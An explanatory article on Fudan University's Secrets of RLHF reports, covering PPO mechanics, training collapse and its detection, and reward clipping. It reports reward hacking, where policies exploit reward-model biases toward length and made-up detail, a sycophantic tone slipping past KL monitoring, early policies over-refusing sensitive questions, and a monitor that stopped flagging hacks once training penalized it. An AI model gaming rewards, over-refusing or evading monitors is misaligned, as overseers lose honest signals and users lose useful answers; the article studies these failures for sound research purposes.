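# Fudan University's Secrets of RLHF studies and the PPO-max recipe

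## What is PPO-based RLHF, and why did the Fudan group take it apart?

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models* is a pair of technical reports by the natural language processing (NLP) group at Fudan University in Shanghai. Both deal with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of turning a language model that only continues text into an assistant that answers people well. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they pick, and the language model then trains to get high scores from that second model. Part I, published in July 2023, examines proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm used in that last step, and presents a more stable version called PPO-max. Part II (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), published half a year later, examines the scoring model and errors in the human comparisons used to train it.

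### The three stages

RLHF starts from a pretrained language model, which has been trained on a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), continues this training on example dialogues until the model replies to a question instead of adding more questions. For its Chinese experiments, the Fudan group made two passes over a million such samples, of which 400,000 were single exchanges and the rest were longer conversations.

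Good example dialogues cost a lot to write, and no collection of them covers everything people care about in an answer. Judging is cheaper. So in the second stage the SFT model produces two responses to the same prompt and a person marks the better one. From many such pairs a reward model learns to give any response a single number. It is usually a copy of the SFT model with one extra linear layer on top, which outputs the score r(x, y) for a prompt x and a response y. The link between scores and human choices is the Bradley-Terry model, an old formula for paired comparisons:

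$$P(\text{chosen beats rejected}) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

(In Part II the first line of this formula has the rejected score twice in the denominator. That is a misprint, and the line below it is right.) Training minimizes the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

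If both responses get the same score, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points higher and rises to 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. A mislabeled pair that the model would otherwise rank correctly therefore produces a large loss and pulls the scores hard in the wrong direction. Part II addresses this problem. The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself, and the scores of two reward models are not comparable.

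In the third stage the SFT model becomes the policy, the usual name in reinforcement learning for whatever chooses the actions. Here an action is the next token. The policy writes responses to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and PPO adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The quantity to maximize is the score minus a penalty:

$$r_{\text{total}} = r(x,y) - \eta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

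The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. It is zero when the policy π^RL gives every token the same probability as the SFT model π^SFT does, and η sets how heavily any divergence is penalized. Wang and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It preserves variety in the policy's answers, because a policy trained only to maximize reward might settle on one high-scoring answer. It also keeps the policy's output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, since nobody has checked its scores on other text.

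*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) still uses this three-stage pipeline and calls PPO the industry standard for the third stage. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a wider choice of algorithms, including several newer ones that do without one of PPO's four models.

### Four models at once

Those four models all take part in every PPO update:

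| Model | Starts as a copy of | Does it change during PPO? | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | SFT model | Yes | The responses |
| Reference model | SFT model | No | The token probabilities from which the KL penalty measures drift |
| Reward model | Trained reward model | No | One score per response |
| Critic | Reward model, in Part I's standard setup | Yes | At each token, a prediction of the reward still to come |

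At 7 billion parameters each, the size Fudan used, the four models take up about 56 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Training needs more memory for the gradients and optimizer data of the policy and the critic. The group ran its experiments on machines with eight 80-gigabyte A100 graphics processors, which few university labs had to spare in 2023.

### From one score to a signal for every token

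The reward model scores the whole response, but the policy chooses one token at a time, so a low score on a 300-token answer doesn't identify which tokens were responsible. PPO uses a critic to distribute the score across the tokens.

Call the critic's prediction just before token t V_t, and the reward that arrives with that token r_t. For every token but the last, r_t contains only the KL deduction. The last one also gets the reward model's score. After each token there is a small surprise:

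$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t$$

It is positive if things look better after the token than the critic expected before it. The factor γ discounts later rewards, and as Lambert notes, RLHF for language models normally sets it to 1. The advantage of a token is how much better that token turned out than the critic expected. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) computes it by adding up the surprise at the token and the later ones, each with less weight than the one before:

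$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1 and decides how quickly the weights fall.

In a made-up example, the prompt is a request for a hiccup cure and the policy outputs "Hold your breath", followed by an end marker. The reward model scores the response 1.0. Two of the tokens each have a log-probability 1.0 higher under the policy than under the reference model, which makes them about 2.7 times as likely. Implementations use this gap on the sampled token as an estimate of the KL divergence. With η = 0.1, the KL penalty lowers the reward at each of those two tokens by 0.1.

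| Token | Reward after KL deduction | Critic's prediction before the token | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 0.9 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| your | 0 | 0.7 | −0.10 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| breath | −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| end marker | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The advantages in the table are calculated from the bottom row up. At the end marker, the critic predicted 0.9 and the reward was 1.0, so the advantage is 0.1. At "breath", the token's penalty was 0.1 and the prediction rose from 0.6 to 0.9, a surprise of 0.2. With λ = 0.9, adding 0.9 times the advantage in the row below gives 0.29. After "Your", the critic's prediction dropped from 0.7 to 0.6. For the same response and score, PPO would make "Your" less likely at λ = 0 but more likely at λ = 0.9, where the later positive surprises outweigh the drop.

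At λ = 0, the advantage estimate depends on the critic's predictions for everything past the next step, which is risky while the critic is still inaccurate. At λ = 1, the later predictions cancel out, so the advantage is the reward that actually followed minus the critic's prediction at the current step. This estimate is affected by all the randomness in the remaining tokens. When the Fudan group compared the two settings, λ = 0 gave lower variance but was numerically less stable in training. They used 0.9 everywhere else, following most earlier implementations.

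PPO then raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the others. Generating responses is slow, so PPO takes several update steps on each batch. (In Part I a batch holds 128 sampled responses and each update uses 32, which makes four updates per pass.) After the first step the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote the responses. PPO corrects for this with the ratio ρ_t, the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the policy wrote it, and it caps what the policy can gain by moving that ratio:

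$$J = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big]$$

Suppose ε is 0.2. "Breath" has an advantage of 0.29, so the objective grows as the word becomes more likely, until it reaches 0.348 at a ratio of 1.2. Above that ratio the objective is flat and the gradient is zero, so this token no longer contributes to the policy update. For a token with a negative advantage, the objective is flat below a ratio of 0.8. The minimum in the formula matters when an update has gone the wrong way. If "breath" has become less likely, the unclipped term applies, and the gradient still pushes its probability back up at full strength.

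Clipping and the KL penalty are easy to confuse because both keep the policy close to another model. Clipping compares the policy with its own version from a few updates earlier, so it limits how fast the policy changes. A policy can stay within the clip range in every batch and still drift arbitrarily far over thousands of batches. The KL penalty limits this total drift by comparing the policy with the frozen reference model throughout training.

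Meanwhile the critic learns from its mistakes by a squared-error loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{critic}} = \mathbb{E}_t\big[(V_t - \hat{R}_t)^2\big]$$

where R̂_t is the reward that did come in from token t onward. In the example that is 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0, against predictions of 0.5, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.9, which gives an average loss of about 0.06. Policy and critic chase each other in this arrangement. The policy needs good predictions to know which tokens to favor, and the critic is predicting the results of a policy that keeps changing. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from the Chinese company DeepSeek that Lambert describes, drops the critic for this reason and to save memory. It samples several responses per prompt, compares each score with the group's average, and gives every token of a response the same advantage.

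### Why open groups struggled with it

By mid-2023 the formulas above were public, but getting them to work on a language model was difficult. One example is MOSS, a chatbot that Fudan's NLP lab put online in February 2023. In their 2024 paper *MOSS*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues explain that they left out reinforcement learning because it is sensitive to its settings and "practically hard to tune". Instead, they used a preference model to label responses with a quality score, trained the chatbot on the labeled text in the ordinary way, and then prompted it for high-quality answers.

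PPO is hard to use partly because it has so many settings. It needs separate learning rates for the policy and the critic, values for η, λ and ε, batch sizes, and a decision on whether and how to rescale rewards and advantages. Seven settings with three candidate values each allow 2,187 combinations, and a single run means generating and scoring responses for thousands of steps with four large models loaded. Failed runs are also hard to spot. The Fudan group found that the training loss could converge and the reward could climb while neither human judges nor GPT-4 rated the responses any better, a failure they call pattern collapse. A lab may therefore pay for a whole run and for human raters before learning that it has to start over.

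The companies that had solved these problems did not publish how. Jiqizhixin, a Chinese technology outlet, announced Part I in *FudanNLP团队最新成果,借助RLHF实现人类对齐的MOSS-RLHF来了*, which points out that OpenAI had named PPO as its algorithm in the paper on InstructGPT, ChatGPT's forerunner, without releasing the training details. Earlier practical knowledge of PPO came mostly from games and automation, where a program may get a reward after many of its moves and does not start with a fluency in language that training could damage. Open groups had to work from old material. As late as October 2023, Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* tried to reproduce OpenAI's first RLHF code, which dated from 2019 and relied on an outdated version of the TensorFlow software library.

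Few good open models came out of all this. In 2024, the Interconnects newsletter's *RLHF roundup* described some new PPO-trained models as the first decent ones near the state of the art since perhaps StableVicuna in April 2023. It left out Fudan's July 2023 release. The omission seems fair because the group was aiming for stability at a modest scale and wrote in Part I that stable training does not guarantee a better final model.

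### The MOSS-RLHF project

The project is named after the chatbot MOSS. The chatbot was named after the quantum computer that runs a space station in the film *The Wandering Earth II*, as Lin (2023) reported for China Daily in *Chinese chatbot to be made open source*. MOSS opened for public testing on February 20, 2023, and demand brought it down within a day, according to TechNode's *Fudan University's ChatGPT-like platform MOSS crashes due to high demand* (2023). Part I ends with an "Easter Egg" page, which suggests that the film's computer probably went through something like alignment training.

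Despite the shared name, none of the experiments in the two reports used MOSS, a 16-billion-parameter model descended from CodeGen, which was built to write program code. For English, the Fudan group trained derivatives of LLaMA-7B, the 7-billion-parameter model that Meta released in early 2023. For Chinese, it trained derivatives of OpenChineseLLaMA, which is LLaMA-7B with further pretraining on Chinese text. According to Jiqizhixin, the plan was to build PPO-max into MOSS later and publish the result as "MOSS-RLHF". The 2024 paper by Sun and colleagues still describes a MOSS trained without reinforcement learning.

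Part I has 27 authors, starting with Rui Zheng, Shihan Dou and Songyang Gao. Some are from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and two, Tianxiang Sun and Xipeng Qiu, had worked on MOSS. Part II also has 27 authors, including two from the surveillance-camera maker Hikvision. Fudan's Vision and Learning Lab joined the NLP group for that paper.

The group released code, models, and data as well as papers. The project's code repository, *MOSS-RLHF* (2023), lists the first releases under July 12 to 14, 2023. They were the PPO code, a Chinese and an English reward model, the English SFT model, and the English policy after PPO. On January 15, 2024, three days after Part II, the group added its code for training reward models and an annotated copy of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. Each pair is labeled with a preference strength, the average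 score gap between the two responses across ten reward models. The release also includes a validation set that GPT-4 relabeled. LLaMA's license kept the group from posting full weights for the English models, so users download the weight differences and add them to Meta's original model.

The group ran most of Part I's experiments comparing PPO settings in Chinese, but it did not publish its Chinese SFT model, citing unspecified limitations. Its list of released data also omits the 39,000 Chinese comparisons that hired annotators labeled. An outside lab can run the same code on the English models, but it cannot repeat the Chinese experiments from the same starting point.

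The repository also reports a best-paper award from the Workshop on Instruction Tuning and Instruction Following at NeurIPS 2023, one of the main machine learning conferences. Xuanjing Huang, who heads the Fudan NLP lab, lists the award too. The paper had a different title at the workshop, *Delve into PPO*, by Zheng, Dou and colleagues. Reviewers did not see authors' names, and the workshop's *Call for Papers* (2023) described the event as non-archival, meaning it published no proceedings.

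### The claims at stake

In Part I, the group claims that constraints on the policy, above all the KL penalty, decide whether PPO works on a language model. They also claim that a collapse shows up in perplexity (how uncertain a model is about its own text), response length and KL divergence but not in reward or loss, and that PPO-max stays stable for 10,000 steps and produces models that people prefer to the SFT models. Part I mostly takes the reward model as given and ends with the question of what to do without a good one. In Part II, Wang and colleagues answer that about a quarter of the HH-RLHF training pairs may be mislabeled, that a vote among ten reward models can find them, and that training reward models with corrected or softened labels and adjusted margins makes PPO steadier. They also propose MetaRM, a method meant to keep a reward model useful as the policy moves away from the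 text the reward model was trained on. Part I treats the KL penalty as critical to stability, but in Part II PPO runs steadily without one once the reward model has learned from cleaner data. If both results hold, some of the instability that Part I attributes to PPO came from the reward model.

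## How does PPO training collapse, and which measurements reveal it?

Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) studied collapse in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* by running plain PPO until it went wrong. They started from their 7-billion-parameter Chinese supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model and trained it on 28,000 prompts, 20,000 that call for a helpful answer and 8,000 that test whether the model stays harmless. The policy's learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁷, about a nineteenth of the SFT rate, and the critic's was 1.65 × 10⁻⁶. Both rates rose to these values over the first tenth of the steps. The group wanted to compare many settings with little compute and stopped each run once they had seen enough, so the curves don't show the best result each setting could reach.

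In the vanilla PPO run, the policy fell into fixed patterns that the reward model overrates, a failure called pattern collapse. The loss converged and the reward kept rising, but the policy's win rate against the SFT model stopped following the reward. Pattern collapse is a form of reward overoptimization, or reward hacking, where the reward keeps rising after the real quality has stopped rising or begun to fall.

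Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a similar problem. Early policies gave the same exaggerated reply to every remotely sensitive question, and recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

### Why the reward and the loss miss it

PPO trains the policy to raise the reward, so a rising reward only shows that PPO is working. The reward rises when answers improve, but also when the policy picks up a habit that the reward model wrongly scores highly. Fudan's Chinese reward model had such weaknesses before PPO began. Zheng and colleagues looked at the test pairs where its scores conflicted most with the annotators' preferences and found that it gave higher scores to notably longer responses, which were partly made up. One prompt asked who the gymnast Zou Kai is. The response that people preferred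 gave his birth date, hometown and titles in one sentence. The reward model gave a much higher score to a longer response that had the wrong birth year and province and said he competed at the Sydney Olympics, which took place when he was twelve.

The losses don't reveal collapse either. The policy loss depends on the advantages, which shrink once the critic has learned to predict high scores, whether or not the responses are good. The critic's loss may even fall during a collapse, because a policy that repeats one pattern gets rewards that are easy to predict.

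### KL divergence, perplexity and length

Part I therefore proposes monitoring the text that the policy writes. Three measurements changed markedly when the reward stopped matching human judgments. KL divergence and response length rose, and perplexity fell.

KL divergence rises because the policy often produces text that the reference model rarely would. Suppose the reference model would start a certain stock paragraph 1% of the time and the policy starts it 90% of the time. When the policy does start it, the sampled estimate of the KL divergence at the first token is ln 90, or about 4.5. The rest of the paragraph may add very little, because both models assign high probability to the continuation once it has begun.

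For a response of T tokens, the policy's perplexity is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi^{\text{RL}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big)$$

A policy that gives every token it writes a probability of 0.5 has a perplexity of 2, and at a probability of 0.9 the perplexity is about 1.1. Perplexity falls during a collapse because the policy gives a probability close to 1 to each next token of its stock response. Response length rises at least partly because this reward model scored long answers too highly.

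These are not three independent alarms. If a trainer sums the KL estimate over the whole response, then

$$\text{KL} \approx T\,\big(\ln \text{PPL}_{\text{ref}} - \ln \text{PPL}\big)$$

where PPL_ref is the reference model's perplexity on the policy's text. Longer responses and lower perplexity both push the KL divergence up, even if the reference model finds the new text no stranger than the old. Some made-up numbers show how strong the effect is:

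| | Tokens | Policy's perplexity | Reference model's perplexity on the same text | KL per response | Tokens × ln(policy's perplexity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 200 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 19 | 139 |
| After a collapse | 340 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 130 | 138 |

(The last column matters for one of the quantities that trainers log.)

### A long tail of scores

An appendix to Part I describes another sign of collapse, which average scores don't show. Zheng and colleagues scored the policy's responses to a held-out sample of prompts at several points in training. The distribution of scores kept its shape while training was stable but had a long tail after the collapse. They attribute this to different prompts having different maximum rewards, and infer that the best version of the policy comes before the collapse.

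Anthropic's experience fits that explanation. When its researchers separated the scores by type of prompt, the policy's harmlessness scores had reached the upper tail of those in the preference model's comparison data, while its helpfulness scores could still rise. A flat refusal is easy to learn and already scores close to the maximum for harmlessness. Fudan also trained on both types of prompt, and splitting its scores the same way would show whether one type produced the tail.

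KL divergence can also miss problems in the tail. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) concludes that a KL penalty does not protect against a reward model with heavy-tailed errors, which give a few responses enormous undeserved scores. For example, the reference model might write a certain kind of response once in 10,000 times, and the reward model might score it 100 points too high. If the policy writes it once in 100 times, the average reward rises by about one point, but the KL divergence is only 0.036.

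### Can KL divergence tell a good run from a bad one?

Part I chose its signals by comparing good runs with bad ones after the fact. It gives no threshold for stopping a run and no false-alarm rate. Response length and perplexity also shifted in the same way early in training under every method the group tried, including the stable ones, so an early change in either is not evidence of collapse. The group suspects that a bias in the reward model caused these shifts. It says the metrics can catch serious deviations but that two models of similar ability are hard to tell apart, and it lists the need for a better indicator of final performance among the study's limitations.

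That leaves KL divergence as the most promising of the three. Anthropic had found that reward during training rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. If the policy changes by a small amount δ, the reward changes in proportion to δ, because the starting policy has not been optimized for reward and so is not at a peak. KL divergence starts at zero and can't be negative, so its lowest-order term is δ². Reward therefore grows as √KL while the change stays small.

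Zheng and colleagues found this relation weak for smaller models, so a small model's departure from the line is a less reliable warning. Anthropic, whose models ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, had also seen instability in its small ones. It suspected that this was because the comparison data came from 52-billion-parameter models, which left the preference model unfamiliar with the kind of text small models wrote. Part I doesn't show whether size is the cause in its own case, since the group did not study model size.

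Even a run that stays on the line may be overoptimized. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, showed this with an artificial setup that made the true quality cheap to measure. A 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model took the place of human judges and labeled 100,000 comparisons. Smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels, and PPO then optimized the policy against one of the smaller models without a KL penalty. The smaller model's score kept growing, eventually about linearly in √KL. The gold score rose and then fell. With d = √KL, it followed

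$$R_{\text{gold}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). By this formula, the gold score falls back to the level of the original SFT model when d is e times as large, which corresponds to about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

This could supply the stopping value that Part I lacks, but only if α and β are known. Gao and colleagues could use one α for all sizes of reward model, but β changed with size, so the peak's position depends on the size of the reward model. Policy size mattered less, as policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The amount of preference data had a less regular effect. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) addresses that gap and treats preference data and policy divergence as separate budgets, with accurate scaling laws as the eventual goal.

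In the same experiments, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps when there was no penalty. A steady rise is thus what PPO normally produces. Later training runs give the same picture:

- In *Closing the Loop* (2026), KL divergence grew from 0.013 to 0.084 in a successful run on school mathematics. A run on harder problems that brought no gain reached only 0.003. There, a KL divergence near zero meant that the policy was barely learning.
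- *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) shows ordinary RLHF overshooting in KL divergence and then coming back down as it converges, so a fixed stopping limit can end a run too early.
- *DAPO* (2025), a method for training models on long chains of reasoning, drops the KL penalty altogether because its designers expect such a model to move far from where it started.

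KL divergence can also stay too low to reveal a problem, because it measures changes in token probabilities regardless of how they affect meaning. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a sycophantic tone, which a policy can adopt with very little increase in KL divergence. Fudan's signals are better suited to detecting cruder collapse, in which the policy gives the same long response to every prompt.

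### How much of the reward is length?

Later work supported Part I's suspicion about the reward model, at least for other reward models of the period. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) noted that earlier reports, including Fudan's, had found that RLHF lengthened responses and had largely treated this as a side effect of PPO. Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B models with PPO on three sets of preference data and grouped the responses by length in 20-token ranges. If PPO improves the content, the reward should rise within each group. On WebGPT, a set of long-form questions, within-group gains accounted for only 2% of the total gain. Nearly all the rest came from longer answers, whose average length rose from 100 tokens to 230. Within-group gains made up 27% of the total on RLCD, a dialogue set, and 53% on technical questions from Stack Exchange, where the SFT model's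 answers were already close to the length limit.

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a reward based only on how close a response came to a target length. Simulated judges preferred the resulting policy to the SFT model 56% of the time on WebGPT, compared with 58% for normal PPO. On RLCD, the length reward did slightly better than normal PPO, at 64% against 63%. They note that the judges may have a length bias of their own. That bias can't be the whole explanation, because picking the longest of eight SFT responses gave longer answers on WebGPT but a win rate of only 48%.

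The length bias is also hard to remove. Balancing the WebGPT comparisons by length lowered the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Measures to limit length during PPO often led to shorter responses than standard PPO, but every successful run still produced longer responses than the SFT model. A monitor that treats growing length as a symptom of collapse would therefore have flagged all of these runs, including those whose responses the judges preferred.

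A policy can also exploit things other than length. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that skip the reward model and train the policy directly on comparisons. Their win rates followed the formula from Gao and colleagues. Correcting for length did not fix the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

Some warning signs of collapse are visible before training starts. In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a student model learns from a teacher model's scores of the student's responses. The researchers ranked the untrained student's responses by those scores. In a setup that later collapsed, the top-ranked responses were the longest and most repetitive, and hardly any were correct. Such responses were rare at first, but training made them common. The same check should work for RLHF, by sampling responses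 from the SFT model, ranking them by reward, and reading the top ones.

### Looking inside the models

Since length and KL divergence also change in good runs, later work looked for signs of collapse in the models' internal activity. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, trained a reward model that has to compress each response into a small internal vector and keep only what helps to predict human preference. In this compressed space, responses that GPT-4 judged to be overoptimized lay far from those of the SFT model. Their Cluster Separation Index groups the policy's responses into clusters, measures the distance from each cluster's center to the nearest SFT response, and adds up these distances weighted by cluster size:

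$$\text{CSI} = \sum_i |C_i|\, d_i$$

In a run with an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high, a much clearer signal than a gradual rise in KL divergence. But using the index requires training the special reward model first, because outliers among the vectors of ordinary reward models were only weakly linked to overoptimized responses. The index also lags somewhat and requires generating responses to a test set. Because it is a sum, its value depends on the number of responses included.

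The 2025 sequel, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, adds the missing threshold. It measures how far each response lies from the center of the SFT responses, relative to their spread in that direction (the Mahalanobis distance). If the SFT vectors follow a normal distribution, this distance can be converted to a p-value, and the method flags responses with p-values below 0.01. The share of flagged responses indicates how severe the problem is. About 1% of the SFT model's own responses should be flagged by chance, which gives a baseline.

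*The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different measurement that needs no special reward model. "Energy loss" is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers entering the policy's final layer, minus the same sum for the numbers leaving it. It was highest in the responses that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking, but it also rose gradually during PPO training in general, so it has the same drawback as KL divergence. All three papers used GPT-4 to decide which responses were bad. The instructions GPT-4 received for InfoRM listed known faults such as excessive caution and repetition, so it is less clear how well the detectors would catch a new kind of exploit.

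Detection of reward hacking has since become more accurate. *IR³* (2026) breaks a reward into separate features and reports over 90% precision in detecting hacked responses, much higher than simple thresholds on the score. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) tracks the policy's internal activity token by token as it writes. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), one model searches for exploits, and an auditor learns to recognize them from the reward model's internal activity. The auditor then reduces the reward for suspicious responses during training.

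A monitor can stop working if it is used in training, though. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) ran 553 labeled responses through models before and after such training. When the monitor had only lowered the reward, it still flagged nearly all the hacking responses, with few false alarms. When the training loss had directly penalized the monitor's reading, by step 720 it raised no alarms in any of three repeated runs. The test used supplied text, so it doesn't measure how well the monitors catch hacks that the trained models write themselves.

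The timing of a collapse also varies by chance. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), a study of models learning to write code, found that the step at which hacking took over differed substantially between repeated runs. A setting that looks stable in one run may fail in the next, so one training curve per setting isn't enough to show that it is stable.

### What a standard trainer logs

Singhal and colleagues ran PPO with TRL, Hugging Face's open-source training library. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the documentation for the current version, lists KL divergence from the reference model and the mean score among the quantities it records. It does not list perplexity, response length or the distribution of scores.

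The list's objective/entropy entry is a poor substitute for perplexity because it is a sum over the whole response, equal to the number of tokens times the logarithm of the perplexity. In the last column of the table above, this sum hardly changes even though the responses get much longer and much more predictable. The policy/entropy_avg entry is an average and would show the drop. The closest entry to a measure of length is the count of end markers. TRL cuts responses off at 53 tokens by default, so a falling count suggests that more of them are reaching the limit.

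The documentation also says that the reward, after the KL deduction, should keep rising if training is working. That is a sound minimum requirement, but a rising reward was misleading in Fudan's collapsed run. TRL also prints sample responses next to their scores, ten times per run by default. These are probably more useful, since a person who reads a page of them will notice a repeated pattern.

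Practitioners have started to publish specific values that signal collapse. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, describes a collapse in which entropy drops from 0.4 to below 0.05 while KL divergence spikes, usually between steps 20 and 50. These figures come from small-scale training in which a program checks the answers, so they may not carry over to RLHF with a learned reward model. In another of Verma's runs, the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Verma advises keeping a judge that plays no part in training.

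Anthropic had a simple version of such a judge in 2022. Its researchers split their comparisons in half, trained a preference model on each half, and used one for PPO and the other only for checking. The two models' scores agreed at first, but later the checking model's scores were lower. Fudan could have done the same with its 39,000 Chinese comparisons, though each reward model would have been trained on half as much data. Anthropic's researchers note that the test isn't conclusive, because both models may make the same mistakes.

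## Does normalizing and clipping rewards or advantages keep training stable?

Collapse begins when the reward model gives wrong scores, so one simple remedy is to change the scores before PPO uses them. Zheng and colleagues tried three ways of doing this in Part I. Tight clipping kept their runs steady for a while, and scaling alone made no visible difference. They recommended score clipping only as a supplement to stronger constraints on the policy.

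### The three operations

Reward scaling divides each score by a running standard deviation, which the trainer updates as new scores come in. If the standard deviation is 1.5, a score of 0.8 becomes 0.53 and a score of 3.2 becomes 2.13, so the better response's score is still four times as large.

Reward normalization and clipping also subtracts the running mean, then cuts off anything beyond a threshold δ:

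$$\tilde{r}(x,y) = \text{clip}\left(\frac{r(x,y) - \bar{r}}{\sigma(r)},\ -\delta,\ \delta\right)$$

With a running mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1.5, the scores 0.8 and 3.2 normalize to 0.4 and 2.0. Clipping at a loose threshold such as δ = 5 leaves both values unchanged. Clipping at δ = 0.3, the tight setting in Part I, reduces both to 0.3.

Clipping protects training from extreme scores. Suppose the reward model mistakenly gives a nonsense response a score of 30, which normalizes to about 20. The critic learns from squared errors, so missing this score by 20 adds as much to the loss as 400 errors of size 1. Clipping the normalized score at 0.3 means the response counts no more than any other high-scoring one.

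But clipping also removes the difference between a decent answer and an excellent one. If the scores follow a normal distribution, only about 24% of them lie within 0.3 standard deviations of the mean. The rest become 0.3 or −0.3, so for most answers the reward shows only whether the score was above or below average.

Advantage normalization and clipping does the same to the advantages after GAE computes them, but the mean and standard deviation come only from the current minibatch, which held 32 responses in Fudan's setup. Subtracting the mean can reverse an advantage's sign. In the hiccup example, the four tokens had advantages of 0.30, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.10 at λ = 1. If they made up a whole minibatch, the mean would be 0.225 and the standard deviation 0.083, so the normalized advantages would be 0.90, −0.30, 0.90 and −1.51. PPO would then make "your" and the end marker less likely, even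 though all four tokens turned out better than the critic predicted.

### What happened in the Fudan runs

The training curves looked much the same with and without reward scaling, and Zheng and colleagues concluded that PPO needs tighter constraints. (The caption under the curves does credit scaling, along with clipping, with some added stability, which is hard to square with the text.)

A weak effect is roughly what one should expect, because dividing all scores by the same number preserves their proportions, and optimizers like Adam, the usual choice for language models, largely cancel a constant factor in the gradient. Scaling does change the relative weight of the KL penalty if the trainer subtracts the penalty afterward. For example, dividing the scores by 1.5 makes the same penalty count 1.5 times as much.

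Tight reward clipping (δ = 0.3) did more to stabilize training, which stayed stable for the whole run, unlike with vanilla PPO. Tightly limiting the advantages had a similar effect. However, the monitored quantities were still trending upward at the end, from which the group reasonably extrapolated that longer training would lead to pattern collapse.

Runs with different clipping thresholds (δ) began similarly. In the second half of training, looser thresholds let the policy change more and reach higher rewards. Because higher rewards don't necessarily mean better answers, Zheng and colleagues found it hard to identify the best δ in a limited number of trials. They report only training curves for these settings, so readers can't tell from Part I which threshold produced the answers people would prefer.

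In an appendix, the group also comb
ines these operations with value clipping, which limits how far the critic's prediction can move from its previous one in an update. Changing the advantages while clipping the value loss led to conflicts during training. Training converged when the group combined reward scaling with value clipping, and when it normalized and clipped both rewards and advantages without value clipping. The appendix doesn't explain the conflict. Value clipping may slow the critic down, so that its errors last longer and end up in the advantages, which are then rescaled.

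The group's advice is to work on the rewards instead of the advantages, clip them loosely, avoid mixing these methods, and add another constraint on the policy. Although tight clipping gave the stability, loose clipping makes sense if the KL penalty does most of the stabilizing and clipping only has to catch extreme scores. PPO-max doesn't quite follow the appendix, since it pairs reward normalization and clipping with value clipping, which is neither of the two combinations that converged.

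### Earlier results from simulated robots

Part I compares these findings with two large studies of PPO outside language modeling. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) trained two simulated walking robots with every on-off combination of four implementation details, using five random seeds for each. They needed reward scaling, among other details, to get the best results.

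Fudan found no such benefit, perhaps because its critic's task differs from the one in robot simulations. A simulated robot usually collects rewards at every step, and the totals grow as it learns to walk, but its critic starts with no information about their size. Fudan's critic starts as a copy of the reward model, so its predictions are on about the right scale from the beginning.

Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) offer some support for this explanation in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* They trained more than 250,000 agents on five simulated robots and found that normalizing the critic's targets was crucial on two, helped slightly on two others and significantly hurt performance on the fifth. They suspected that normalization changes how fast the critic learns.

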